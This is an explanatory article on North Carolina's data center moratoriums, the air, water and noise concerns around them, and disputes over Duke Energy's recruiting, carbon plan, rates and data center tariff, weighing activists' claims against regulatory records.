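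Council members said they were mainly waiting to see whether the legislature would restore some of the city's zoning powers, regulate data centers directly or pass a statewide moratorium, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). This is a sensible reason to wait, but a weaker argument under a statute that calls for new facts. The World Resources Institute's research on data centers' effects gives the city a better one. The city said in September that it needed more time to study that research, WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026) reported.

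### Durham County, Mooresville and the objections

On August 25, Durham County's commissioners approved a nine-month moratorium on large data centers. This aligned the county with the city of Durham, whose pause runs until May 2027, according to Michaels and Chen (2026) in *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers*. Coordinating the two pauses makes sense because a developer could otherwise avoid the city's by building just outside the city limits.

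Mooresville's commissioners unanimously approved a 12-month moratorium. The town said it would review its zoning standards and cited other communities' concerns about electric capacity, water use and noise, according to WSOC-TV's *Mooresville approves 12-month ban on new data centers* (2026). Developers had already withdrawn a plan for a massive data center there, so the moratorium is mainly a precaution against future proposals.

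Business groups object that moratoriums discourage investment. Gary Salamido, who heads the North Carolina Chamber, told Carolina Journal that companies want a predictable process and that moratoriums "certainly send a message." Two Republican state representatives, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, argued that the data centers would go to Virginia or overseas instead. Some Charlotte council members relayed labor unions' complaints that the moratorium was keeping union members from getting new work.

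These drawbacks have probably been modest so far because so much construction is exempt. Local pauses can also push projects into neighboring counties, which is one argument for a single statewide rule.

### Air pollution

Residents at many of the local hearings raised the same concerns about air, water and noise as NC WARN's ads. Charlotte's staff broadly agreed that data centers can have these effects, but their August summary included no measurements.

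Data centers pollute the air nearby mainly through their backup generators. Operators install these, along with battery systems, to keep servers running through a power outage, as the Rockefeller Institute's *Cloud, Cables, and Megawatts* (2026) explains. The generators often burn diesel, which produces nitrogen oxides and fine particles that can irritate or damage the lungs. Digital Moore's Chapel would need more than 130 generators of 3 megawatts each to back up its full 400 megawatts.

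Backup generators normally run only for tests and during outages, so their yearly emissions are far lower than the number of engines suggests. But some data centers generate their everyday power by burning gas on site, which the World Resources Institute says creates continuous air pollution. NC WARN's claim is much stronger for those sites. Charlotte is considering a rule that would limit fossil-fuel systems at data centers to emergencies and testing. (Emissions from the power plants that supply data centers are a separate and potentially larger issue.)

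NC WARN links the pollution to asthma and cancer. The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network (NCEJN), which supports the moratoriums, says air pollutants from data centers nationwide could trigger nearly 20,000 cases of asthma symptoms a year. About 25 million Americans have asthma, so that would be less than one case a year for every 1,000 of them, though the rate would probably be higher near large sites. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies diesel exhaust as a carcinogen, but the risk to neighbors depends on how much they breathe.

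Air permit applications, such as Amazon's for Richmond County, are more useful than a national estimate for judging how a particular data center in North Carolina would affect its neighbors.

Operators can reduce the pollution by fitting generators with exhaust controls, testing them one at a time and keeping them away from homes. Charlotte could require developers to submit an air quality assessment, but it can't set stricter emission standards on its own.

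### Water

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, which carries heat away but uses the water up. Others circulate the same water in a closed loop or cool with air. Charlotte's staff found that designs using less water tend to use more electricity.

NC WARN's figure of several million gallons a day, enough for a town of 50,000, looks too high for Charlotte. City staff estimated that a data center under construction near University Place, almost certainly PowerHouse, could use up to 1.2 million gallons a day in summer, about as much as 4,000 homes (Turner, 2026, *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns*). At 2.5 people per home, that is a town of 10,000. PowerHouse is one of the two biggest data centers planned in the city, and it would use less than this on an average day.

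NC WARN's figure may come from permits. A flyer by NCEJN (2026) makes a similar claim but says that many data centers are "permitted" to use several million gallons a day. Companies often get permission to use more water than they expect to need, so permitted use shouldn't be treated as actual use.

Meta opened a data center in Forest City, North Carolina, in 2012, and the town manager, Janet Mason, told WFAE that officials were "shocked at how little water they used." That may not be true of newer sites. Rob Cox, an energy expert at UNC Charlotte, said in the same story that most data centers until now were built for storage and that the shift to AI is just beginning. AI chips use more power in the same space, so they produce more heat for the cooling system to remove.

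Even 1.2 million gallons a day could be a serious problem for a small town, or for a larger one during a drought. NCEJN's August flyer said 97 of the state's 100 counties were in drought. Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when supplies may already be short.

Some data centers use less local water by cooling with air, immersing their equipment in liquid, or using treated wastewater, according to the World Resources Institute. Charlotte can't require a particular cooling system because the state building code governs that, but Senate Bill 730, which stalled in the legislature, would require closed-loop cooling.

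Developers also say that critics lump very different buildings together. NAIOP Charlotte's *Data Centers in the Charlotte Region* (2026) points out that "data center" can mean a 30,000-square-foot installation inside an office building or an AI campus drawing more than 1,000 megawatts. This is a fair criticism of NC WARN's petition, which has no size threshold, but a weaker defense of developers' plans in Charlotte, where PowerHouse and Digital Moore's Chapel account for about 98% of the expected power.

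### Noise

The noise comes mostly from fans and other cooling equipment, which run day and night, and occasionally from generators. NCEJN says cooling systems produce 85 to 95 decibels, well above World Health Organization guidelines. The figure can't show how loud the noise is for neighbors without the distance at which it was measured. Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 90 decibels at 10 feet would be about 54 at 640 feet, roughly the level of a quiet conversation.

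That calculation probably underestimates the noise from a large data center. Hundreds of fans together are louder than one, and because they are spread along the building, the sound fades more slowly at first. The usual decibel scale for environmental noise also gives little weight to low frequencies, which travel well and pass through walls more easily than high-pitched sounds. A steady hum can therefore keep someone awake even if the meter reading seems acceptable, so NC WARN's claim about lost sleep is plausible for people who live close by.

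Charlotte's staff concluded that data center noise varies with a site's design, surroundings and operation. Developers can reduce it with sound barriers, quieter fans and more space between the equipment and the nearest homes. The city can already issue violations when sound exceeds its limits, and it is considering new wording in its noise ordinance to address low-frequency hum.

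## NC WARN's case against Duke Energy's recruiting and building plans

The power plants that supply data centers may do more harm than anything on the sites, and NC WARN holds Duke Energy responsible for them. The group argues that Duke recruits data centers to North Carolina and then uses their demand to justify new gas and nuclear plants. Duke profits from building the plants, customers pay for them, and the gas plants add to climate change. NC WARN made this argument in June 2026 at the Utilities Commission's hearing on Duke's carbon plan.

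### Duke's recruiting and the June hearing

Duke does recruit data centers. Its chief executive, Harry Sideris, had already talked about working with local governments to attract them to Duke's territories, including the Carolinas, according to WFAE's *At state hearing, Duke Energy faces questions over its role* (2026). Duke was also playing a growing role in attracting factories, because makers of semiconductors, batteries and electric vehicles need a lot of power too, according to Axios' *Duke Energy's influence grows in recruiting new business to North Carolina* (2024).

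On June 9, NC WARN's attorney, Matthew Quinn, suggested to Duke's executives that the company had run an "economic development campaign" that brought in data centers. Kendal Bowman, Duke's North Carolina president, answered that population growth was also raising demand, WFAE reported. Warren (2026) wrote in *Scandal at Duke Energy Hearing Kills the Case* that Bowman confirmed Duke uses "this same aggressive recruiting" in North Carolina, citing a point 63 minutes into a recording of the hearing. WFAE's story includes no such admission, and "aggressive" may be Warren's word rather than Bowman's.

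Warren was comparing Duke's work in North Carolina with a remark Sideris made to investors. As NC WARN quotes it, Sideris said Duke had a team whose goal, "7 days a week, 24 hours a day," was to "get these things signed quicker." NC WARN added "recruiting" in brackets before "team." Without that word, the remark is about closing deals faster, possibly with companies that had already approached Duke. It shows that Duke badly wants data centers, but not that Duke is luring ones that would otherwise go elsewhere. The exact wording also comes from NC WARN, whose letter to Stein links to the slides for Duke's earnings call, not to a transcript.

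Duke told WUNC (2026) that it offers no energy incentives to attract data centers. Sideris told Fortune (2026) that they come because Duke plans both the grid and the power plants, so it can tell a developer exactly how long a connection will take. Stein's office had also found that data center companies care most about getting power quickly. If so, Duke attracts data centers partly by being good at connecting them, which would be hard for a governor to ban.

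NC WARN also says that Duke spends millions of dollars of customers' money on recruiting each year, but the group's *Duke Energy Recruits Data Centers to NC Using Millions of Customer Dollars* (2026) gives no breakdown. The amount is plausible for a company of Duke's size, but it is unclear whether customers or shareholders pay for the recruiting.

Warren's June 25 letter to Stein, NC WARN's *As Data Center Scandal Grows* (2026), asked the governor to challenge Duke's "monopoly power," stop it from recruiting data centers, and impose a statewide moratorium. The letter called Duke's behavior "criminal" but didn't name a law that Duke had broken. It also said Stein had to act personally because the Commission would not rule for at least six months, but the Commission ruled in less than five.

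The letter's best evidence came from the Public Staff, the state agency that represents customers. According to NC WARN, a Public Staff witness testified that Duke was favoring shareholders over ratepayers by signing large customers "overzealously." That criticism carries weight because the agency is not an activist group and often settles with Duke. NC WARN says the agency also recommended a one-year pause on new data centers. The agency wanted the Commission to impose the pause, but NC WARN cited the recommendation in asking the governor for one. NC WARN's October petition asked for two years.

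### How Duke profits from building

Duke earns its profit on its rate base, the depreciated value of its plants and equipment. It pays for these with borrowed money and shareholders' money, called equity. Customers cover the interest on the debt and pay a profit on the equity. On November 16, 2026, the Commission approved a 53% equity share and a 9.8% return on equity for both of Duke's North Carolina utilities, matching a July settlement, according to secwatch.observer's *NCUC approves Duke Energy Carolinas and Progress rate settlements with 9.8% ROE* (2026), a summary of Duke's filing with federal securities regulators.

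Suppose Duke builds a plant for $1 billion:

1. Shareholders put in 53% of the money, or $530 million, and lenders put in $470 million.
2. At a 9.8% return, shareholders earn about $52 million in the first full year.
3. Customers also pay the interest, the income tax on the profit, the running costs and a yearly depreciation charge that gradually pays back the $1 billion.
4. As depreciation shrinks the plant's value, the profit shrinks with it. If the plant depreciates evenly over 40 years and the return stays the same, shareholders earn a little over $1 billion in total, on top of getting their $530 million back.

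The return is a target, and Duke can earn more or less. Investors could have put the $530 million somewhere else, so building makes shareholders richer only if 9.8% is more than they would have accepted. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, thought it was. In a rate case for Duke Energy Carolinas, the larger of the two utilities, he recommended 7.4%, according to NCDOJ's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Fights to Save North Carolina Families*. At that rate the same plant would earn $39 million in its first year, so by Jackson's standard about $13 million of the $52 million is more than Duke needs.

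Duke tells investors much the same thing about building and profit. In February 2026 it raised its five-year construction budget by $16 billion to $103 billion across six states, and linked that spending to 9.6% growth in the asset base on which it earns a return, according to MarketBeat (2026). NC WARN is therefore right that Duke has an incentive to build. But that incentive applies to anything Duke owns, including solar farms, batteries and reactors, so it can't by itself explain why Duke would choose gas over a big solar farm. It does help explain why Duke might resist customer-owned solar panels, which earn Duke nothing and reduce the amount of power it sells.

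Sideris told E&E News that the investments are necessary to serve the Southeast's growing economies, new factories and data centers. Duke also says that selling more power can lower everyone's bills by spreading its fixed costs, though that depends on the rates and contract terms the Commission sets for large customers. A plant can be both profitable for Duke and necessary, so much of the dispute is about how much demand will grow.

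### How much demand is coming

Utilities forecast that winter peak demand, the highest demand on the coldest days, will rise 1.7% to 2.58% a year from 2026 to 2040, according to North Carolina Utilities Commission figures. Compounded, that is an increase of 27% to 43%.

Data centers account for much of this, but estimates differ. Ouzts's *Duke Energy agrees to explore a cleaner way to power data centers* reported Duke's prediction that they could make up over 80% of its future demand. This must refer to growth in demand, since Duke already serves millions of homes. In February, WFAE reported that population growth and existing customers make up about a third of the new demand and economic development makes up the rest. It also reported that data centers will be 75% of that economic development by 2030, which would make them about half of the new demand. The two reports may cover different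 periods or different groups of customers.

By either figure, data centers are Duke's main reason for building, but not the "sole justification" NC WARN has called them. Without them, Duke would still expect more residents, electric cars and factories, and would still have old coal plants to replace.

A single data center can change a local forecast. The North Carolina Department of Commerce cites a former textile mill in Rockingham County that an AI company is converting into a 100-megawatt data center. Running nonstop, it would use about 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, compared with about 500,000 for all the county's homes.

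Many proposed data centers will never open, however. Developers can ask a utility about power for little or no money, and they often ask several utilities about the same project. A letter of intent is a firmer sign of interest. An electric service agreement is a contract, and Duke's usually include minimum payments and a fee for leaving early. Duke's spring 2025 report to regulators, as S&P Global (2025) described it, shows how few inquiries had become contracts:

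| Stage | Projects | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Customer interest | Not given | 43,000 megawatts |
| Advanced negotiations | 4 | 705 megawatts |
| Letter of intent | 22 | 4,669 megawatts |
| Signed service agreement | 9 | 540 megawatts |

Only about 1% of the interest had turned into signed agreements. Duke doesn't plan for all 43,000 megawatts, but it counts advanced projects that haven't signed. Its spring 2023 forecast included eight of them, with a peak demand of 1,350 megawatts, and by late 2025 it was reporting 38 large projects, according to *Analyzing Duke Energy's 2025/26 Proposed Carbon Plan* by NCSEA, a clean energy association.

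More customers have signed since then. Across its six states, Duke had 4.5 gigawatts of agreements with data centers in February 2026 and 7.6 gigawatts in May, when Sideris told analysts, "We continue to seize the growth" (Utility Dive (2026)). Utility Dive reported that by August the total was 7.8 gigawatts and data centers needing more than 5 gigawatts were under construction. These totals don't show how much is in North Carolina, but the construction makes it much harder to call demand speculative.

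NC WARN says Duke's witnesses conceded at the hearing that electricity use has fallen over the long term despite population growth, and that Duke's past forecasts were consistently too high. The group calls the forecasts "exaggerated," which implies intent, but many American utilities made the same mistake in the 2000s and 2010s, when efficient lighting and appliances held demand down. That record is a good reason to distrust forecasts, though less so signed contracts.

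Two of the group's claims are also in tension. Warren said that Duke builds for demand that "ultimately never materializes," but also that Duke's recruiting brings in "energy-guzzling" data centers. If the data centers don't come, other customers may be left paying for idle plants. If they do, the demand is real, even if Duke encouraged it, and someone has to supply it. NC WARN has reason to worry about both outcomes, but stricter contracts would address the first, while a moratorium makes more sense for the second.

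Stein's office also doubted the forecast. It commissioned a study, Energy Futures Group's *North Carolina Power Pathways* (2026), that modeled one scenario in which only the large customers that had begun the process of connecting to the grid came online, and another in which large customers agreed to use less power when the grid was strained.

Duke already has some of that flexibility. Sideris told Fortune that its contracts allow it to cut power to data centers for 50 hours a year, on very cold mornings and very hot afternoons, and said Duke has plenty of power "99.99% of the time." Fifty hours is about 0.6% of the year, so 99.4% would be closer. Utilities build some plants mainly for those few hours, and every data center that can switch to its own backup power reduces the need for such plants, though the backup usually comes from diesel generators.

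### Duke's plan and the 2030 target

Duke's proposed carbon plan, filed in October 2025, would add more than 12 gigawatts of gas plants, Ouzts reported. Particle.news' *Duke Energy’s Carolinas Plan Tilts to Gas and Nuclear*, a news digest, lists five combined-cycle plants, which run for much of the day, and seven combustion turbines, which mostly run when demand peaks. The proposal also included 4 gigawatts of solar and 5.6 gigawatts of batteries by 2034, and left open the option of building small and large nuclear reactors. It included no wind power before 2040.

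NC WARN puts the cost at $63 billion but doesn't explain how it got that figure. In April it said Duke would add $60 billion to "the rate system" in the Carolinas in four years. The two figures are close, so the $63 billion may include power lines and other grid work as well as power plants.

A 2021 state law required the Commission to cut carbon dioxide emissions from Duke's power plants by 70% from 2005 levels by 2030, and to reach carbon neutrality by 2050. In 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 266, which dropped the 2030 target and kept the 2050 one. Stein vetoed it, but lawmakers overrode the veto that July with the help of a few House Democrats. The bill mattered less in practice than it might seem, because the Commission had already in 2024 excused Duke from planning to meet the 2030 target, according to Business North Carolina's *NC regulators OK Duke Energy resource plan*. But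 the bill did remove any fixed deadline before 2050.

Gas plants can run for 40 years or more, so one that opens in 2032 could still be running in 2050. Duke plans to eventually replace the natural gas with hydrogen, which produces no carbon dioxide when it burns. Energy Futures Group says Duke assumes it can convert all its new gas plants to run entirely on hydrogen by 2050. The group tested what would happen if that took longer. Hydrogen made without fossil fuels is still scarce and expensive, so the 2050 conversion is one of the plan's weakest assumptions.

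Duke was also considering keeping its Belews Creek, Cliffside and Marshall coal plants open two to four years longer, partly because of changes in federal policy. Glen Snider, one of its planners, said Duke still intended "to be out of coal over the coming decade" and remained committed to carbon neutrality by 2050 (S&P Global (2025)).

### NC WARN's alternative

NC WARN wants Duke to replace its coal and gas plants with what it calls local solar-plus-storage: solar panels on roofs, parking areas and unused land, paired with batteries. The group's expert witness, the engineer Bill Powers, told the Commission in written testimony that North Carolina has enough room for this. NC WARN says this approach would be faster and far cheaper than new gas or nuclear plants.

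In its June releases, NC WARN first said that Powers had "provided evidence" for this and later that he had "proved" it, noting that Duke chose not to contest the testimony at the hearing. That choice is weak evidence, because lawyers often decline to question a witness whom they don't expect to sway the regulators. NC WARN gets more support from the Public Staff, which, according to NC WARN, testified that Duke underestimated the potential of batteries.

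Gas and coal plants produced about 56% of North Carolina's electricity in 2023, according to figures in Business North Carolina. The state generates roughly 130 million megawatt-hours a year, and a megawatt of rooftop solar produces about 1,400, so replacing the gas and coal share with rooftop solar would take around 50,000 megawatts of panels, more than 20 times as much solar as the Commission approved in November. The state would also need enough batteries to get through long winter nights, when demand can peak just before sunrise.

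Rooftop solar usually costs more per unit of electricity than a large solar farm, although it needs less land and fewer new power lines. NC WARN's plan therefore seems more convincing as a way to avoid some new gas plants than as a quick replacement for all the existing ones. The Sierra Club and its allies proposed meeting new demand with a broader mix that included energy efficiency, flexible data centers, renewables and batteries.

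### What the Commission decided

On September 18, 2026, the Commission voted 3–1 against Duke's plan for a 255-megawatt gas turbine in Richmond County that would have cost $584 million. By the arithmetic above, the turbine would have earned Duke about $30 million in its first year. The commissioners wanted to know how much of its power data centers would use and who would pay for it, according to Wagner's *In rare step, NC Utilities Commission denies Duke Energy permission to build* (2026). In their order, they called the cost "staggering" and noted that Duke had signed a White House pledge to protect ratepayers but had not shown how far the turbine was meant to serve data centers, according to DiGangi's *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over ‘staggering’ cost* (2026). None of them objected to gas itself. The three votes against Duke came from Republican appointees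 and the one vote for it from a Democrat, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Duke's $584M NC Gas Peaker Denied Over Data Center Cost Worries* (2026).

Two months later, the Commission approved most of what Duke proposed to do next. It issued its carbon plan order on November 16, six days after NC WARN announced the ads. The vote was unanimous, with one commissioner not taking part. The North Carolina Utilities Commission (2026) listed the main decisions:

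| Resource | Duke's 2025 proposal | November 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | More than 12,000 megawatts | About 3,840 megawatts, 2030–2033 |
| Solar | 4,000 megawatts by 2034 | Up to 2,300 megawatts of new solar, 2032–2034 |
| Batteries | 5,600 megawatts by 2034 | Up to 5,400 megawatts by 2034 |
| Nuclear | Small or large reactors | Up to $440 million for development; no decision to build |
| Coal | Extensions of two to four years at three sites | Later retirement for certain units; new analysis in 2027 |

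The Commission's order covers only near-term steps, while Duke's total covers a longer period, so the gas figures don't mean that the Commission cut Duke's request by two-thirds. The Commission also authorized up to $55.6 million for early work on Bad Creek II, a project that would store energy by pumping water uphill.

The nuclear decisions must be especially galling for NC WARN because they let Duke update its license paperwork for large reactors at Shearon Harris and the Lee site in South Carolina. The group counts the cancellations of both projects among its victories.

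The Commission said its order would support economic growth while balancing reliability, energy security and cost. It let Duke keep planning for a 22% reserve margin by 2031, or 22% more generating capacity than the highest expected demand. It also emphasized that it revisits the plan every two years and can adjust it if the forecasts change. Although this is a carbon plan, the Commission's press release doesn't discuss emissions. WWAY's *Regulators approve Duke Energy’s long-term plan including more natural gas* (2026) reported that the plan is still meant to move toward carbon-neutral electricity by 2050.

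If the approved combined-cycle plants, about 2,730 megawatts in all, ran at 65% of capacity, they would emit around 6 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as 1.3 million cars. Some of their electricity would replace dirtier power from coal, but less of it would do so while the coal plants stay open. Methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines would cause further warming.

Duke Energy (2026) welcomed the order as an "all-of-the-above plan" that would support growth while "working to keep bills in check." NC WARN said the Commission had "once again rubber stamped" Duke's plans. Sierra Club's *NCUC issues carbon plan, pushing Duke Energy's expensive fossil fuel projects forward* (2026) objected that the order relied too heavily on forecasts that include "speculative projects that may never get built." It also criticized an earlier Commission decision to cancel the 2026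 round of bids for solar contracts. Canary Media's *It’s official* put the lost solar at about a gigawatt. But David Neal of the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the Sierra Club in the case, said the group appreciated the solar and batteries the Commission approved.

"Rubber stamped" fairly describes much of the November order but not the Commission's record this fall, since it rejected a turbine in September. Duke still needs a separate certificate for each new gas plant, so the Commission can revisit the same questions about data centers. But approval in the plan helps Duke in those cases. When the Commission approved an earlier gas plant, it cited the modeling in Duke's previous plan as evidence of need, even though that modeling was almost two years old, according to Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *NCUC's Approval of Second Big Gas Plant*. Duke's next plan is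 due in fall 2027, when it should be clearer how many of the promised data centers have opened.

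## Who pays for the power data centers use

On November 16, the day it approved the carbon plan, the Utilities Commission raised Duke Energy's rates and approved a new rate schedule for data centers. Large data centers will have to sign long contracts and pay for most of the power they reserve, even if they don't use it. The Commission has not yet decided how much these data centers will owe for new power plants, which account for most of the money involved.

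### How the costs reach household bills

Connecting a data center requires equipment that serves nobody else, such as a substation and the line leading to it. A large data center may also overload transmission lines it shares with other customers, which Duke would then have to strengthen. If enough data centers open, Duke will need new power plants as well.

Duke typically spreads the cost of added service across all its customers through rate cases, according to News From The States. In a rate case, the Commission decides how much money a utility may collect and from whom. Duke adds up its costs, including its profit. The Commission then divides the total among classes of customers, such as households and factories, based partly on how much power each class uses when demand is highest, and each class's rates are based on its share.

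Connection equipment is the easiest cost to charge to the right customer because only one customer uses it, but it can still end up in everyone's rates. Duke Energy Carolinas initially included three connection projects for large customers in its 2026 rate case. They were worth $173.2 million, WSOC-TV reported.

The cost of shared transmission lines is harder to assign. A stronger line can make the grid more reliable for a whole region, so a data center's owner can argue that other customers there should help pay for it. Those customers can answer that the old line was good enough for them.

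The cost of power plants is the hardest to assign to one customer, because every plant feeds the whole grid and nobody can trace where its electricity goes. The gas turbine that the Commission rejected in September would have cost $584 million for 255 megawatts. Allowing for Duke's 22% reserve margin, a turbine of that size could support a data center of about 209 megawatts, at a cost of about $2.8 million per megawatt of data center. Households would pay part of this if the Commission spread the cost across all customers, and they could pay more if the data center closed early or never opened.

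Duke has so far handled these risks in individual contracts, which large customers sign after a transmission study, according to Nelson Mullins' *Developments on How Duke Energy Integrates Data Centers*. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a particular data center covers its costs. That is a good reason to have a large load tariff, which is a public set of rates and contract terms for very large power users.

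### How a data center could lower bills

Duke bases its argument that data centers can lower other customers' bills on the fixed costs of its plants and lines, which it has to pay no matter how much electricity people use.

Suppose a small utility has 1,000 megawatts of demand and $100 million a year in fixed costs, or $100,000 per megawatt. A 100-megawatt data center then opens. The effect on other customers depends on whether the utility has to build anything for it, and on what it charges:

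| Situation | Yearly cost to other customers, per megawatt |
|---|---|
| No data center | $100,000 |
| Spare capacity is enough; everyone pays the same rate | $91,000 |
| New plants and lines cost $20 million a year; everyone pays the same rate | $109,000 |
| Same new costs; data center pays $20 million | $100,000 |
| Same new costs; data center pays $25 million | $95,000 |

A data center lowers everyone's costs if the utility has capacity to spare. If the utility has to build more, other customers benefit only when the data center pays more than it costs to serve.

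Spare capacity was a stronger argument in the past. Jeremiah Johnson, an engineer who studied how data centers affect electricity costs, told NC State University (2026) that American power demand was roughly flat for almost 20 years but has risen significantly in the past couple. Duke now wants thousands of megawatts of new gas plants, so it can't have much to spare at the busiest times. So for most large data centers, Duke's argument depends on the price they pay.

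### The July settlement

Duke filed its rate requests in November 2025. It asked for about $1 billion more a year for Duke Energy Carolinas by 2028 and $729 million for Duke Energy Progress, its other North Carolina utility, according to Carolina Journal's *NC energy report warns of rising rates amid demand boom*. Residential rates at Duke Energy Carolinas would have gone up 18%.

In July 2026, Duke Energy Carolinas settled with the Public Staff and several other parties, including major corporate customers, according to Port City Daily's *Duke Energy-stakeholder agreement pares down residential rate increase to 9.5%* (2026). The settlement reduced the residential rate increase to 9.5% over two years. Duke also accepted a 9.8% return on shareholders' money, down from the 10.95% it had requested, according to McDowell News' *Duke Energy, N.C. officials reach deal on rate hike*. Its existing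 rate of return was 10.1%, WHQR reported.

Duke described the same increase as 3.7% a year. *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally* (McLaughlin, 2026) explained that this is an average across all types of customers, including factories. Over two years, the average increase comes to about 7.5%, compared with 9.5% for households.

The settlement took the three connection projects out of the rate case, which lowered what other customers would pay now. But it may only have delayed the cost, because Duke can ask for the $173.2 million in a later case. The Public Staff kept its right to argue that other customers shouldn't pay.

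Duke also agreed to a fast-track process for writing a large load tariff before the new rates took effect in January 2027. Until then, Duke had only promised to negotiate the tariff. Attorney General Jeff Jackson refused to sign the settlement because he thought the residential increase was still too high. The North Carolina League of Conservation Voters' *Duke Energy Reduces Rate Request* quotes him saying in a social media video that Duke could "come down significantly, and still meet demand." Stein, who was not a party to the case, called on the Commission to impose a tariff.

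### The federal pledge

On July 23, Duke signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a set of voluntary commitments promoted by President Donald Trump. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had already signed. As quoted in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Gov. Stein, AG Jackson Will Hold Duke Energy to New Federal Data* (2026), the pledge commits companies to "build, bring, or buy" the new power they need and to pay the full cost. Companies also agree to pay for all the grid upgrades their data centers require and to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states.

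If companies kept these promises in full, data centers would add almost nothing to other people's bills. But the pledge is voluntary, and state regulators decide which customers Duke may charge for which costs. "A promise in Washington doesn't lower a power bill in North Carolina," Jackson said. Jackson and Stein asked Duke to make the same promise to the Utilities Commission, which could enforce it. Stein also wanted a binding tariff that would charge data centers "their full freight," and a program that would let them choose and pay for their own power plants.

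Duke's spokesperson, Jeff Brooks, told McLaughlin that the company agreed with the principle that large customers must pay the costs of serving them. The same day, Duke announced Customer Protection Plus, a framework under which data centers would make long-term commitments, fund their connections, and provide financial protection in case they cancel or shrink their projects. Duke said this could save existing customers billions of dollars over the long term. That is possible if data centers pay more than it costs to serve them, as in the last row of the example, but it depends on contract terms that Duke had not yet submitted to the Commission.

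### The October deal

The Commission wrote its own model tariff and asked for comments. On October 6, Duke instead filed a settlement it had reached with data center operators. Turner (2026) reported in *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff* that environmental groups thought the settlement fell short on some key points.

In Winckler's press release, *Duke Energy proposal fails to hold data centers accountable*, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy and its allies said they liked Duke's proposed minimum bill, which would help ensure that data centers pay for the grid equipment Duke builds for them. But they said Duke was asking for far too little money upfront and letting customers leave too cheaply. Eddy Moore, the alliance's decarbonization director, called the exit terms an "escape hatch" that could let data centers pay only 25% of their remaining electricity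 costs.

If that description is right, a data center that left with ten years remaining on its contract, at $27 million a year, could pay about $68 million of the $270 million it owed. Other customers might lose less than the unpaid amount, because Duke could sell the power to someone else, possibly quickly, since new data centers in the state are waiting for power. But if the AI industry shrank, many data centers might leave at once, and Duke would have trouble replacing them.

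The groups also objected that the deal did not create a separate customer class for data centers, as the Commission's model would have done. The Commission divides Duke's costs among customer classes, and rate schedules set what each customer pays. If data centers share a class with factories, it is harder to see how much Duke spends to serve the data centers, and a rate that looks high can still be too low to cover that cost.

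Jackson was much more positive, calling the tariff a "massive step forward" (Turner, 2026, *NC Attorney General Jackson calls Duke Energy's data center tariff*). He had turned down the July settlement, so his support was not automatic. His praise is also compatible with much of the criticism. Nick Jimenez, a lawyer for the clean energy groups, said Duke and the data center companies had "gone from opposing any large load tariff" to proposing one with many of the right protections, but in too lenient a form. The deal was a big improvement on confidential contracts but weaker than the Commission's proposal.

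### NC WARN's charges

*Duke Energy’s Latest Lie* (Heilman, 2026) made two main charges about the October deal's contents: it left out billions of dollars in new power plants, and the "upfront" payments for grid upgrades were only letters of credit.

Heilman is right that a letter of credit is a guarantee and not a payment, because the bank pays only if the data center breaks its contract. If a data center needed $50 million of transmission upgrades and paid in cash, Duke would receive the money at the start and other customers would pay nothing for the upgrades. With a letter of credit, Duke finances the work and recovers the money through rates over many years.

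Heilman goes too far in adding that other customers would otherwise bear the costs. A data center that keeps its contract helps pay for the grid through its monthly bills. Whether other customers pay anything depends on how the Commission divides the cost of the upgrade and whether those bills are high enough. Letters of credit do suit Duke, though, because it can earn a profit on a line it finances itself but normally not on one a customer has paid for.

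The charge about power plants is stronger. The clean energy groups also described the deal's protections mainly in terms of grid upgrades. Data centers would still pay a share of the cost of Duke's plants through their ordinary rates, but that share may be less than the cost of the new plants they make necessary, and they would stop paying it when they leave. The pledge Duke signed in July called for companies to pay the full cost of new power, so the deal NC WARN describes would not have fulfilled it.

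NC WARN also complained that Duke negotiated the deal inside a rate case, which shut out many interested parties. According to Heilman, Commissioner Donald van der Vaart agreed that the process was exclusive and said it was not an "adequate vehicle" for the issue. His criticism was about the process, so it doesn't show that the terms were bad. It is still fair, because the tariff could affect millions of customers and, as Winckler reported, the public had no chance to comment on the settlement. "Backroom deal" is a less fair description of the whole process, because the clean energy groups took part in the rate case and filed two rounds of comments on the Commission's model, and the Commission was free to change what Duke proposed.

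### Federal rules for transmission

On October 9, three days after the settlement, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved separate rules for Duke Energy Carolinas. FERC regulates transmission between utilities, while the state commission sets the rates Duke charges its retail customers. The federal rules probably matter most when a data center buys power from a city-owned utility or a cooperative that depends on Duke's lines. Without the federal rules, a data center might avoid the state's protections by choosing a supplier other than Duke.

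Howland (2026) reported in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns* that the rules aim to protect Duke's customers from the cost of connecting very large users. FERC commissioner David Rosner called them "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections." He added that consumer protections were inadequate across the country and that FERC might need to do more.

### What the Commission ordered in November

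The state commission approved a data center schedule on November 16 but changed some of its terms. EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026) reported that the schedule applies to data centers with more than 50 megawatts of demand, and that those above 100 megawatts must sign contracts of at least 15 years. An automated summary of Duke's filing on secwatch.observer gave 100 megawatts as the threshold for the schedule itself. That figure is probably the contract threshold, since Focal News' *Duke Energy Rate Hike Approved by NC Utilities Commission* (2026) also gave 50 megawatts for the schedule.

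At either threshold, the schedule will cover the kind of project that worries people most but exclude most of the state's existing data centers. Charlotte's two very large projects, PowerHouse and Digital Moore's Chapel, are well above 100 megawatts. The state's existing data centers average only about 9 megawatts each (800 megawatts across 93 sites).

The table compares what critics said about the October deal with the terms the Commission approved:

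| Issue | October 6 deal, according to critics | November 16 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payment | A minimum bill, to help cover new grid equipment | Billing on at least 75% of the contracted demand |
| Connection equipment | Too little money upfront | Data center must contribute to equipment built for it |
| Transmission upgrades | Letters of credit | Letters of credit; the division of some costs is undecided |
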